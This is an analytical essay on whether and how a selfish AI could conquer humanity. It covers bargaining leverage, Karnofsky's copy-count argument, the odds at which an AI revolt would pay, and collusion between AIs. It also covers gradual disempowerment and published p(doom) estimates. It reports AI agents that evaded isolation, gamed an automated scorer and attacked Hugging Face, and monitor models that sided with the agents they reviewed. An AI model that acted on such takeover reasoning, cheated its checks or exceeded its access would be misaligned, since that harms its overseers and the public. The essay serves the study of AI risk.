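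The first reply matters even to someone who cares only about humans, and it requires only that the AI prefer some futures to others, not that it be conscious. The second would apply even if protecting the AI did nothing to make humans safer.

Long, Sebo and Sims similarly conclude in *Is There a Tension Between AI Safety and AI Welfare?* (2025) that there is a moderately strong tension between AI safety and AI welfare. Safety researchers confine AIs, deceive them in tests, monitor them and alter their goals, all of which would raise serious moral questions if done to people. Contracts would ease the tension where an AI accepted confinement or testing in return for something it wanted, but they wouldn't remove it, because the AIs that most need confining may be the ones that refuse. Not building such AIs would avoid the problem, so people worried about AI welfare and people worried about safety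 can both support Bengio and Elmoznino's proposal.

### Which AIs would keep the bargain

Mohseni puts a number on how much leverage humans need over an AI that doesn't care about them. Let h be the share of all resources that humans need to be as well off as they were before AI. A deal that gives them this much is possible only if

h < (1 − θ) + γ

Here θ is the fraction of its full productivity that the AI would keep without human help, and γ is the damage humans could do to it if talks failed, as a fraction of its full output. Suppose h is 0.1. If the AI would keep 85 per cent of its productivity without us, and we could do damage worth 3 per cent of its output, it might accept such a deal, because 0.15 + 0.03 is 0.18, which is more than h. If it would keep 95 per cent, the total falls to 0.08, which is less than h, and no such deal is possible. Even when one is possible, a skilled bargainer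 may leave humans with less.

Contract law enters this condition only through γ, the loss from breaking it. Mohseni argues that once humans had lost their leverage, something else would have to enforce the law for it to still bind AIs. If the enforcer were another AI, we would depend on its goodwill, and if it were built into the AI itself, it would be a form of alignment. He therefore thinks that any device for binding AIs to future terms should be in place while humans can still halt AI development.

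Salib and Goldstein's proposal could work for an AI that is strong enough to be dangerous but would lose a lot in a war, expects to trade for years, and relies on human courts to protect what it owns. An AI that rents its servers from one company, sells designs to another and keeps its savings in a bank fits this description, however selfish it is. If it owned its servers, the power plant and the robots that repair them, it would lose much less by closing the courts.

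## What an AI would need in order to conquer, and when trying would pay

An AI that owned its servers, its power plant and its repair robots could defy human courts and keep running, but it would still have to defeat humanity, and step 5 is the claim that it will. Dung claims in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* that if an AI is capable of disempowering humanity and tries to do so by 2100, it will succeed by then. That follows only if "capable" means certain to succeed. In the ordinary sense, a tennis player can be capable of beating the world champion and still lose nine matches out of ten.

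### What winning would take

To conquer the world from a single data centre, an AI would have to be far better than its human opponents at something that decides the outcome, such as designing weapons, breaking into computers or persuading people. It would need freedom to act, which it would lack if its operators watched everything it did and could stop it. It would also need robots, or people willing to do physical work for it, and enough electricity and chips to outlast the fight. Finally, any other AIs strong enough to stop it would have to cooperate.

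Some of these can make up for others. A sufficiently persuasive AI could talk people into freeing it from its operators. But persuasion alone can't repair a broken turbine.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a school of thought that expects a small lead in AI to become decisive. On this view, once AIs do most of the work of AI research, whoever is ahead improves fastest and the gap keeps growing. The leader then invents weapons and defences that easily neutralise everyone else's. This gives it a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough superiority to dominate the rest of the world militarily and economically. Members of this school expect the AI's builders to hold that advantage. Others expect the same rapid progress but think the AI will escape human control.

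Intelligence may not turn into military power so quickly. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report the objection that even the most brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production. They also report Fearon's argument that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces from a disarming strike, even one planned by a superintelligence. But they add that speculating about this might be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. This comparison is a good reason not to rely on any particular defence, but it doesn't show that every defence can be overcome.

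Rendall and colleagues also think that humans could not control a determined superintelligence any more than small children could control an adult. A child can keep an adult locked in a room if the door is strong and the key is on the outside. The adult's best hope is to persuade the child to open it, and Rendall and colleagues expect an AI to be good at persuasion. They cite a 2026 paper by Kobi Hackenburg and others, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*.

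### Karnofsky's 300 million workers

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AIs no cleverer than people could win by weight of numbers. His argument starts from the fact that training an AI takes far more computation than running it. He assumes that training the first human-level AI takes 10³⁰ operations, and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second. The computation used for training could therefore run the AI for

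10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds

which is about 300 million years, or a year's work by 300 million copies. That is about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population and over a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces. The copies wouldn't sleep either, so each could work more than four times as many hours as a person with a 40-hour week. They could also earn money to rent more computers, and find ways to run more copies on each one.

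Karnofsky had 2036 in mind. Epoch AI estimates that the chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million frontier agents, which suggests that his numbers are not far-fetched. However, that estimate covers the world's supply of chips, and it doesn't show whether each agent could replace a human worker.

Karnofsky argues that software could be dangerous even without bodies. If hundreds of millions of highly skilled humans on another planet were trying to bring down our civilization over the Internet, he says, we would be right to worry, because they could make money, recruit allies and operate machines from a distance.

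He accepts that our ability to switch off servers would make conquest harder for the AIs. They would need a base safe from shutdown, and he expects them to get one by finding human allies, deceiving the company that runs them or striking a deal with a government. Once the AIs could do enough damage from that base, countries might hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack some small states today. Until then, most of the AIs would behave themselves, as most people who want a revolution avoid hopeless attacks on the government.

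Building only a few human-level AIs might not solve the problem. The world would still be full of computers that could run more of them, which the researcher Carl Shulman calls "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". A single escaped AI might then multiply with little competition.

Karnofsky openly assumes that AIs all over the world coordinate to overthrow humanity "for some weird reason", so that he can ask whether they would win. This is a large assumption, but a fair way to test their strength. If the AIs are selfish, however, their cooperation also needs explaining.

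### When nobody replaces the chips

An AI could defeat every army and still lose control later if its hardware wore out. It relies on miners, power engineers, chip factories and the people who repair the factories' machines. If a tenth of its chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, it would have about a third left after ten years. A war that wrecked the chip factories would therefore do the AI lasting harm even if the AI won.

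This gives an AI a strong reason not to attack too early. If it did, it would have to keep people working by paying, deceiving or forcing them, as human conquerors usually kept the peasants on the land. Forced workers could sabotage the work, and they would have far more opportunities to do so in a chip factory than in a wheat field.

Robots that could build and repair other robots would end this dependence. Karnofsky expects people to largely give AIs this kind of power themselves, because letting AIs operate vehicles, factories and military drones will be profitable. AI's dependence on human industry is therefore a good reason to doubt that an AI could conquer us soon, but a weaker reason to think it never could. How long we stay protected depends largely on what people choose to automate.

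### AIs that inform on each other

Many companies and governments will have powerful AIs, and these might keep each other in check. Karnofsky replies that this balance of power won't help if the AIs want something different from what we want and are willing to work together. The outcome would then depend on the AIs' total strength compared with ours.

A selfish AI, however, has little reason to take risks for other AIs. It would rather let the others fight, and it might do better by reporting the plot to humans for a reward. If each conspirator independently has a 1 per cent chance of informing, a plot with 100 members has a 37 per cent chance of staying secret, and one with 700 has less than a 0.1 per cent chance.

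Copies of the same AI may not decide independently, though. If 700 copies face the same choice with the same information, they may all report the plot or all keep quiet, and the chance that it stays secret could be close to 99 per cent. Conspiring is therefore easier for copies than for AIs of different designs, and a company that runs its whole security system on one model takes a greater risk than one that uses several.

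The conspirators would also have to think about what happens after they win. Suppose AI *A* has a strength of 45, AI *B* has 30 and humans have 25, and the stronger side always wins. *A* and *B* together could easily defeat humanity, but *B* would then be alone with the stronger *A*, so *B* should refuse to join. If *A* attacked humans alone, *B* should help them, since their combined strength of 55 would beat *A*'s 45. Humans should refuse to help either AI destroy the other, because they would lose to the survivor. Every possible war of conquest needs an ally who would be left alone with a stronger winner, so nobody can start one.

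Humans survive in this example although they are the weakest party and neither AI cares about them. The peace ends if *A*'s share of the total strength rises above half, since it can then beat the other two together. It also ends if *A* and *B* find a way to make binding promises to each other, or merge into one AI with a shared goal. If humans fell so far behind that they added almost nothing to either side, neither AI would have a reason to protect them from the other.

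### When a gamble on conquest pays

Even an AI with some chance of winning might not try. Let V be the value it places on a successful conquest, C the value of continued peace, and L the value of what it has left if it tries and fails. If its chance of success is p, an attempt has an expected value of pV + (1 − p)L. It should try only if this is greater than C, which means that

p > (C − L) / (V − L)

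Suppose conquest would give the AI all the world's resources, peace would give it a fifth, and a failed attempt would leave it with nothing. The minimum chance of success that would justify an attempt depends on how much the AI values additional resources.

| How the AI values resources | Value of a fifth, if everything is worth 1 | Chance of success it needs |
|---|---|---|
| By the square of the amount | 0.04 | 4% |
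| In proportion to the amount | 0.2 | 20% |
| By the square root of the amount | 0.45 | 45% |
| A fifth gives 95% of full satisfaction | 0.95 | 95% |

All four AIs are equally selfish and would take the world if there were no risk, but they differ in how much risk they would accept. The first would gamble on a very small chance of winning, because it values a fifth of the world so much less than the whole. The last has satiable preferences, like the AI that was content with one data centre, and would turn down a gamble with a 90% chance of winning.

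People can influence these thresholds. If they gave the AI that values resources proportionally two fifths of them instead of one fifth, it would need a 40 per cent chance of success. If its share stayed at one fifth but the fight would destroy 30 per cent of everything, V would fall to 0.7 and it would need a chance of about 29 per cent. Leniency after a failed revolt would lower the threshold. If the AI could still keep a tenth of the resources, it would need only an 11 per cent chance. The worst policy is to threaten an AI with certain deletion while it can still fight, because C then falls to the level of L and any chance of success is worth taking.

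A selfish AI whose chance of winning is high enough to make an attack worthwhile may still wait until it is stronger, if nothing threatens it in the meantime. Its good behaviour is therefore weak evidence that it will never attack.

The formula also assumes that the AI knows its chances. Suppose a thousand AIs each need a 20 per cent chance of success to make an attempt worthwhile, but actually have 5 per cent. None of them should try. But if one in a hundred overestimates its chances badly enough, ten will try, and if their attempts are independent, there is about a 40 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. The first failures would probably alert people, though, and lower the odds for the rest.

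### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI set tens of thousands of AI agents to work on ExploitGym, a collection of tasks that test hacking ability. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from each other, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and they got into its internal systems and several of its private records.

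The agents were trying to cheat on a test. Many of the tasks were impossible to complete as instructed, and the agents had worked out how to produce the right answers anyway. But they believed an automated scorer would read the records of their work and disqualify cheats. METR found that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 21 wanted to help other agents or the group. METR used AI to classify these motives and did not have time to check the results in detail. OpenAI was not running the check that the agents feared, so the agents could have handed in the answers they already had.

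The attack shows that AI agents can break into a real company's systems without a human telling them to, but not that they could have held on to what they took. Early on 12 July, many of the agents stopped running at once, including all the main coordinators of the attack. METR thinks an outside process probably ended them. Hugging Face locked out the others the next day. The agents had skill and more freedom than anyone intended, but they ran on OpenAI's computers and had no secure supply of their own. OpenAI reports that agents compromised more of its own infrastructure over the following week, a period that METR's investigation did not cover.

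The evidence about coordination is more worrying. One agent gave out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and others recruited volunteers, managed shared tools and developed signals for telling each other to wait or stop. They sometimes duplicated work or came into conflict. But of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined it, even though they recognised that it was unethical and outside their task.

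A conspiracy of 700 is thus less far-fetched than the calculation with independent informers suggests. About 95 per cent of the agents were copies of a single internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. They also had similar tasks and the same scorer to fool. One researcher told METR that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in some situations, which may explain part of their behaviour. We can't infer from this whether AIs built by rival companies, with conflicting goals, would cooperate as readily.

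The agents also don't look selfish in the sense that step 2 requires. Several volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances, so that others could learn from the results, and some ended their runs early as a result. One agreed to such an experiment when it thought the scorer would disqualify it anyway, reasoning, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." In the formula, its C was hardly greater than its L. Another agent, which still hoped to pass, abandoned a similar experiment because the risk to its own task was too high. These agents seem to have cared about passing the test and helping each other pass. An AI that valued its own survival for its own sake would have been much less willing to end its run for the group.

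Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, gives her personal view in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). She writes that the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the cheating known six months earlier. She thinks that within another six months, agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. They might then recruit newer models and gradually gain control of the company, while governments and armies come to depend on its AIs.

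One reader replied that most routes to a takeover would not be open to AIs within six months. Another thought Cotra's date applied only to the hidden operation, which fits what she wrote. Her estimate of AIs' progress so far is based on the number of agents, how well they cooperated, how ambitious their goals were and how much they deceived. AIs could make the remaining progress on all four and still be unable to run a power station. But by her account they wouldn't need to, because the company and its customers would keep the power on.

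Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also argues that AIs that coordinate with each other could make a later takeover easier, even if they care mostly about the task in front of them. For example, they might weaken a company's security or set up lasting access to its systems, which more ambitious models could use later.

The investigation shows a difficulty with using AIs to defend us from AIs. The records were so long that METR had to rely on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the attack, to read them. The copies often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reviewing, and one summary did not make clear that an agent's action was malicious. METR did not catch the copies lying, but could not rule it out.

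### Losing control without a fight

Humanity could also lose control of its future without being conquered. Amadori and colleagues contrast a sudden takeover by an AI that had pretended to cooperate with a slower process, usually called gradual disempowerment, in which people cede control step by step as AIs replace them throughout the economy, politics and society.

Hendrycks's story of companies that stop checking their AIs could end this way even if none of the AIs were selfish. Companies that overruled their AIs would make less money, and governments might hand over budgets, policing and defence for similar reasons. After thirty years, perhaps nobody would remember how to run these things without AI. People would have supplied all the chips and electricity. No AI would have had to defeat anyone, want power or take a gamble, so the threshold for a gamble doesn't matter here.

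This counts as conquest if the AIs stop people from taking control back, because the AIs have then taken lasting control against humanity's will, even if no one has used violence. If the AIs step aside and people find that they can't manage, people have become dependent, which may be disastrous but isn't conquest.

In *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'*, Gregory Stock (2026), a biophysicist who does not expect AI to doom us, suggests that an AI might prefer this slow route. He imagines an AI of middling intelligence deciding to make humans its servants while letting them believe that it serves them. It would have them build power stations, make chips, mine rare earths and put it in control of their weapons. Stock jokes that people are already doing all this, and asks why a superintelligence would want to get rid of such cheap and willing workers. He also thinks an AI would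 have little reason to compete for the Earth, because computers work best in the cold, dry conditions of space.

Stock is right that a selfish AI should not destroy useful workers. But people would build data centres for profit whether or not an AI was planning to use their labour, so the building isn't evidence of such a plan. Humans may also be useful only temporarily. Stock goes on to imagine an AI that does want to be rid of us. It waits a hundred years while people train robots to do everything humans do, then switches itself off, and a world that can't function without it goes dark. A selfish AI would do this only if it had another way to keep itself running, but by then the robots might provide one.

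An AI that ruled by the deception Stock imagines would have conquered us without a fight. People would have agreed to each step only because the AI had misled them about what they were agreeing to, and we don't usually think that someone who signs a contract because of fraud has willingly accepted its terms.

AIs can also gain power without disempowering humans. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, describes a takeover as AI systems seizing power in a way that leads to human disempowerment, and asks what else would have to be true for a gain in power by AIs to have that result. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, similarly separate the claim that AIs might seek power from the claims that they might get it and that this could be catastrophic.

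Suppose a city puts an AI in charge of its flood barrier. The AI gains the power to drown the city, but the citizens can live safely on land that used to flood. They have more control over their future than before if they can still close the barrier by hand and replace the AI. Otherwise, their safety depends on the AI choosing to keep the water out.

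## How probable the whole chain of steps is

For the popular argument's prediction to come true, someone has to build a conscious AI, and then all five steps have to hold. If each of these six conditions has a 90 per cent chance of holding once the earlier ones do, the chance that all six hold is 0.9⁶, or about 53 per cent. At 80 per cent each, it is about 26 per cent, so the conclusion can be unlikely even when every step is likely.

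### Conditional probabilities

The words "once the earlier ones do" matter. The probability of two things together is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

where the last term is a conditional probability, the probability of B if A is true. Using the probability of B on its own can give a badly wrong answer when the two have a common cause.

Suppose we think a selfish AI is equally likely to be overwhelmingly strong or only about as strong as humanity. A strong AI has a 90 per cent chance of attempting conquest and would win 90 per cent of its attempts. For a weaker one, both figures are 10 per cent. The strong AI therefore tries and wins 81 per cent of the time and the weaker one 1 per cent of the time, so the overall chance of conquest is 41 per cent. Multiplying the average chance of an attempt by the average chance that an attempt would succeed, both 50 per cent, gives only 25 per cent.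 That is too low because an attempt is evidence that the AI is strong, which raises the chance of victory given an attempt to 82 per cent.

### How splitting a claim can mislead

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) multiplies the probabilities of six premises and discusses how this method can go wrong. People find it hard to imagine what they would believe if the earlier premises had come true, so they may underestimate how closely the later ones are connected to them. They are also reluctant to call anything nearly certain. Someone who never goes above 90 per cent for any step will give a claim at most 53 per cent after splitting it into six steps, and at most 12 per cent after splitting it into twenty. Yudkowsky calls this mistake the "multiple stage fallacy". Carlsmith replies that using very few steps can hide how many things must happen for a prediction to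 come true.

The conclusion can also be true if one of the steps is false. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that the rivalry between an AI and humans becomes a fight, and that the AI would win half of all such fights. The chance of conquest by the five-step route is then 20 per cent. But even without a fight, people might give up control because they have no hope of resisting. If that happens in 30 per cent of the cases without a fight, it adds 18 percentage points (0.6 × 0.3), for a total of 38 per cent.

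Other routes to disaster don't involve an ambitious AI. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes five ways that AI could lead to the death of all or nearly all humans, depending on whether a state, an institution, an individual, an AI or nobody intends it. Humanity has to avoid all five, and if each had an independent 5 per cent chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be about 23 per cent. Critch and Tsimerman stress that none of these futures is inevitable.

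However, some replies to the multi-step objection are about other risks from AI. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, consider the argument that a catastrophe depends on many "if-then" conditions and that the failure of any one would prevent it. They call this argument incorrect because AI already does harm and because even a benign machine would be disastrous in the wrong hands. Those are good reasons to worry about AI, but they don't make the chain from consciousness to conquest any more probable.

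### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 report, written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, contains the best-known attempt to assign probabilities to an argument of this kind. He asked how likely it was that, by 2070, AI would cause an existential catastrophe by seeking power in ways nobody intended. An existential catastrophe is, roughly, an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures humanity could realistically achieve. Each probability below assumes that the earlier premises are true.

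| Premise | Probability | Nearest of the five steps |
|---|---|---|
| People can build, at a reasonable cost, highly capable AIs that make plans and understand what power would do for them | 65% | None |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | None |
| It is much harder to build such AIs without unintended power-seeking than to build ones that have it but still look attractive to use | 40% | Takes the place of 1 and 2 |
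| Some of these AIs seek power and together do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 3 and 4 |
| They permanently disempower almost all of humanity | 40% | 5 |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | None |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5 per cent. Carlsmith said he would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that don't fit all the premises. In May 2022 he reported that his estimate had risen to more than 10 per cent, so his original figures are mainly of historical interest, though his reasons for them are still useful.

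He gave the third premise only 40 per cent partly because he expected tests to reveal many faults before anyone released the AI. An AI might hide its faults, but he considered this a fairly specific behaviour that developers would be looking for. He also doubted that $1 trillion of damage, about six times the damage from Hurricane Katrina, would necessarily lead to humans losing all control. He expected a good number of "warning shots" first, and thought people might respond with recalls, new laws or even worldwide bans. The attack on Hugging Face looks like such a warning. Whether it makes a catastrophe less likely depends on how companies and governments respond.

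The result is very sensitive to the inputs. When Carlsmith put in low and high values for each premise, he got answers from about 1 to about 40 per cent. He also tried a version with only three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 per cent, which again gave about 5 per cent. This is a weak check, as he acknowledged, because he was by then used to thinking about the original six.

The estimate also rises if we treat some of the premises as settled. Companies now compete to build AI agents that plan, so a reader today might put the first two premises at close to 100 per cent. Multiplying Carlsmith's other four figures would then give about 10 per cent.

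None of Carlsmith's premises mentions consciousness or selfishness. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates them as claims about things like misalignment, power-seeking and disempowerment. Its closest concept to consciousness is "situational awareness", an AI's knowledge that it is an AI and of whether it is still in training. An AI could have this knowledge without having experiences. Carlsmith discusses the moral status of AIs separately, as a reason for treating them with care. His fifth premise doesn't require a war either, since he thinks an AI could gain much of its power peacefully, by selling useful goods and services. So his estimate includes many AIs that wouldn't satisfy steps 1, 2 or 4.

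### The case for near-certainty

Yudkowsky and Soares are far more pessimistic in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. They consider this outcome inevitable only if such a system is built, and they want governments to agree to prevent that. The condition includes much of what Carlsmith was uncertain about.

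They also argue that several of the five steps are unnecessary. In their view, a superintelligence doesn't have to be conscious, as long as it reliably steers events towards some outcome. It doesn't have to be selfish either. They expect an AI to end up wanting something strange, because engineers adjust its billions of internal numbers until it behaves well in training, without choosing what it will want. Similarly, evolution gave people a taste for sugar because it supplied energy, and people then invented sweeteners that supply none. Humans might also die without a fight, as a side effect of the AI's factories and power stations. They compare step 5 to a chess game in which a beginner can be sure of losing to a grandmaster without knowing which moves the grandmaster will make.

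This leaves roughly three uncertain claims: that the AI's wants would leave no room for us, that it would act on them, and that it would succeed. To be 95 per cent sure of all three, Yudkowsky and Soares would have to be about 98 per cent sure of each, given the ones before it. The last is easy to accept for an AI that far surpasses all of humanity. I find it much harder to be 98 per cent sure of the first, because an AI that learned from human writing and earned rewards for helping people might care about us just enough to spare us. A defender can reply that an AI powerful enough to get exactly what it wants would turn even a small error in its values into a disaster, which is a serious worry but doesn't prove the claim.

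Thorstad objects that an AI could find power useful without pursuing it to the point of catastrophe, which is a reason to lower the probabilities Carlsmith gives his fourth and fifth premises. If we cut them from 65 and 40 per cent to 20 and 10 per cent (my figures, not Thorstad's), the probability of the whole chain falls from about 5 per cent to 0.4 per cent. Someone can therefore accept most of Carlsmith's estimates and still think the risk is less than a tenth of what he calculates.

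### Stories in which humanity survives

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, approach the question from the other end, by asking what could save us over the next few thousand years. They describe four possibilities:

- **Technical plateau:** extremely powerful AI turns out to be too hard to build.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would lead to it.
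- **Alignment:** powerful AIs exist, but their goals keep them from destroying us.
- **Oversight:** people reliably detect and disable the AIs that would destroy us.

If either plateau happens, no AI becomes strong enough for step 5. Oversight also blocks step 5, by stopping the AI before it can win. Cappelen and colleagues define alignment so broadly that an AI interested only in obscure mathematics would count as aligned, and even a selfish AI might count if it was content with one data centre.

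They see problems with all four. A plateau would have to come early, because millions of AIs no cleverer than people might be dangerous. A ban requires rival countries to give up a technology that each of them wants. An AI may compete with us for resources or control. And oversight has to work for a very long time. If it had a 0.1 per cent chance of failing disastrously each year, the chance of at least one failure in a thousand years would be about 63 per cent.

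Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail, so Cappelen and colleagues multiply the chances that each story fails given that the earlier ones have failed. If each story has a 50 per cent chance of saving us, the risk of destruction is 6.25 per cent. If each has a 10 per cent chance, the risk is about 66 per cent, and if each has a 90 per cent chance, the risk is 0.01 per cent. Between these last two cases, a ninefold difference in each story's chance of failure produces a 6,561-fold difference in the risk. Cappelen and colleagues consider the most optimistic figures unreasonable and put the risk at 5 per cent or more.

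The stories can also interfere with each other. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety device stops an AI from destroying a small city. Because this oversight works, nobody imposes the ban on further research that might have saved everyone, and in 2040 a stronger AI gets past the device and destroys humanity. A simple chain can miss this kind of feedback. In *What are the odds?*, a commentary on their article, Grossi (2025) also warns about the philosophical limitations of "linear" models of risk.

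In another commentary, Dung argues that the method gives only an upper bound on the risk, because someone who overlooks a way humanity could survive will overestimate the danger. Arguments like Carlsmith's give a lower bound, because they may leave out ways humanity could be destroyed. He recommends using both. If the lower bound were higher than the upper bound, at least one of the estimates would be wrong.

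Dung's example of an overlooked story is a world with many superintelligent AIs, none of which can seize control because the others would stop it. In their reply, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept this as a fifth way to survive. If it too had a 50 per cent chance of working after the other four had failed, it would halve the 6.25 per cent risk. They suggest a simple model in which each AI has a 20 per cent chance of being aligned with human values. If there is only one superintelligence, humans have a 20 per cent chance of surviving. If there are many and they bargain instead of fighting, the aligned fifth might secure about a fifth of all resources, which would be plenty for humans. But the AIs might fight, or the aligned ones might be weaker because making them safe reduces their abilities.

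They agree that their method can overestimate the risk, but doubt that it does so by much. They argue that if you have listed all the usual reasons why a friend might skip your party, she probably won't skip it for some other reason. This comparison doesn't seem to me to justify their confidence, because we know from experience why people skip parties, but have no experience of a civilisation dealing with superintelligence.

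### What the published estimates measure

Researchers often call the probability of an AI catastrophe "p(doom)". The best-known recent estimate comes from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic. In September 2026, after a colleague resigned over the company's conduct, he put the chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) notes that this was his personal view and he considered the risk from current models low.

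*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) collects several older figures, including one from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the results of a 2023 survey of AI researchers. Amadori and colleagues repeat two estimates by Dan Hendrycks, 20 per cent in 2021 and 80 per cent in 2023.

| Who | Event | By when | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
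| Carlsmith, 2022 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | 2070 | Over 10% |
| Bengio, 2023 | AI "turns out catastrophic" | No date | 20% |
| Hendrycks, 2023 | Existential catastrophe from AI | No date | 80% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | An "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction, if AI outperforms humans at every task | No date | At least 10%, according to 38% of them |
| Amodei | Something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation | No date | 10–25% |
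| Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills all humans | About 2036 | Over 10% |

These figures describe different events, so averaging them would be misleading even though they look similar. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that "doom" may mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilisation, and that there is no standard method for calculating its probability. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats extinction and collapse as separate outcomes. Cappelen and colleagues count extinction, near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. They leave out cases in which AIs rule but let people run their own lives, although this would be conquest if the AIs had taken power against our will.

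Carlsmith and Hubinger both say "more than 10 per cent", but their estimates cover different periods. A steady risk of 10 per cent per decade would add up to about 37 per cent between 2026 and 2070. The researchers in the survey were told to assume that such an AI exists, so their figures would be lower if they also allowed for the chance that it never does. The survey is also three years old, and most of its respondents gave a probability below 10 per cent.

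More surveys might not bring experts closer together. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to analyse arguments about AI from interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast. Optimists and pessimists about existential risk disagreed mainly about forecasts and about what causes what, and seldom about present facts. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the much more pessimistic Roman Yampolskiy agreed about the current state of the technology but differed over how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures. Averaging people's guesses can't settle questions like these, though new evidence eventually could.

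None of the estimates is about a selfish, conscious AI. Extinction could happen without conquest if terrorists used an obedient AI to make a plague, and conquest could happen without extinction if a conquering AI kept people alive. Someone who thinks machines can't be conscious could accept Hubinger's figure and still give the popular story no chance.

An estimate of the chance of AI takeover is closer, but it still leaves most of the question open. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of a takeover by 2070, and that in one takeover out of five the AI would be conscious and acting for its own sake. The chance of conquest by such an AI is then 2 per cent. If they also think there is only a 4 per cent chance that anyone builds one by then, they must believe that a selfish, conscious AI, once built, would have a 50 per cent chance of conquering us.
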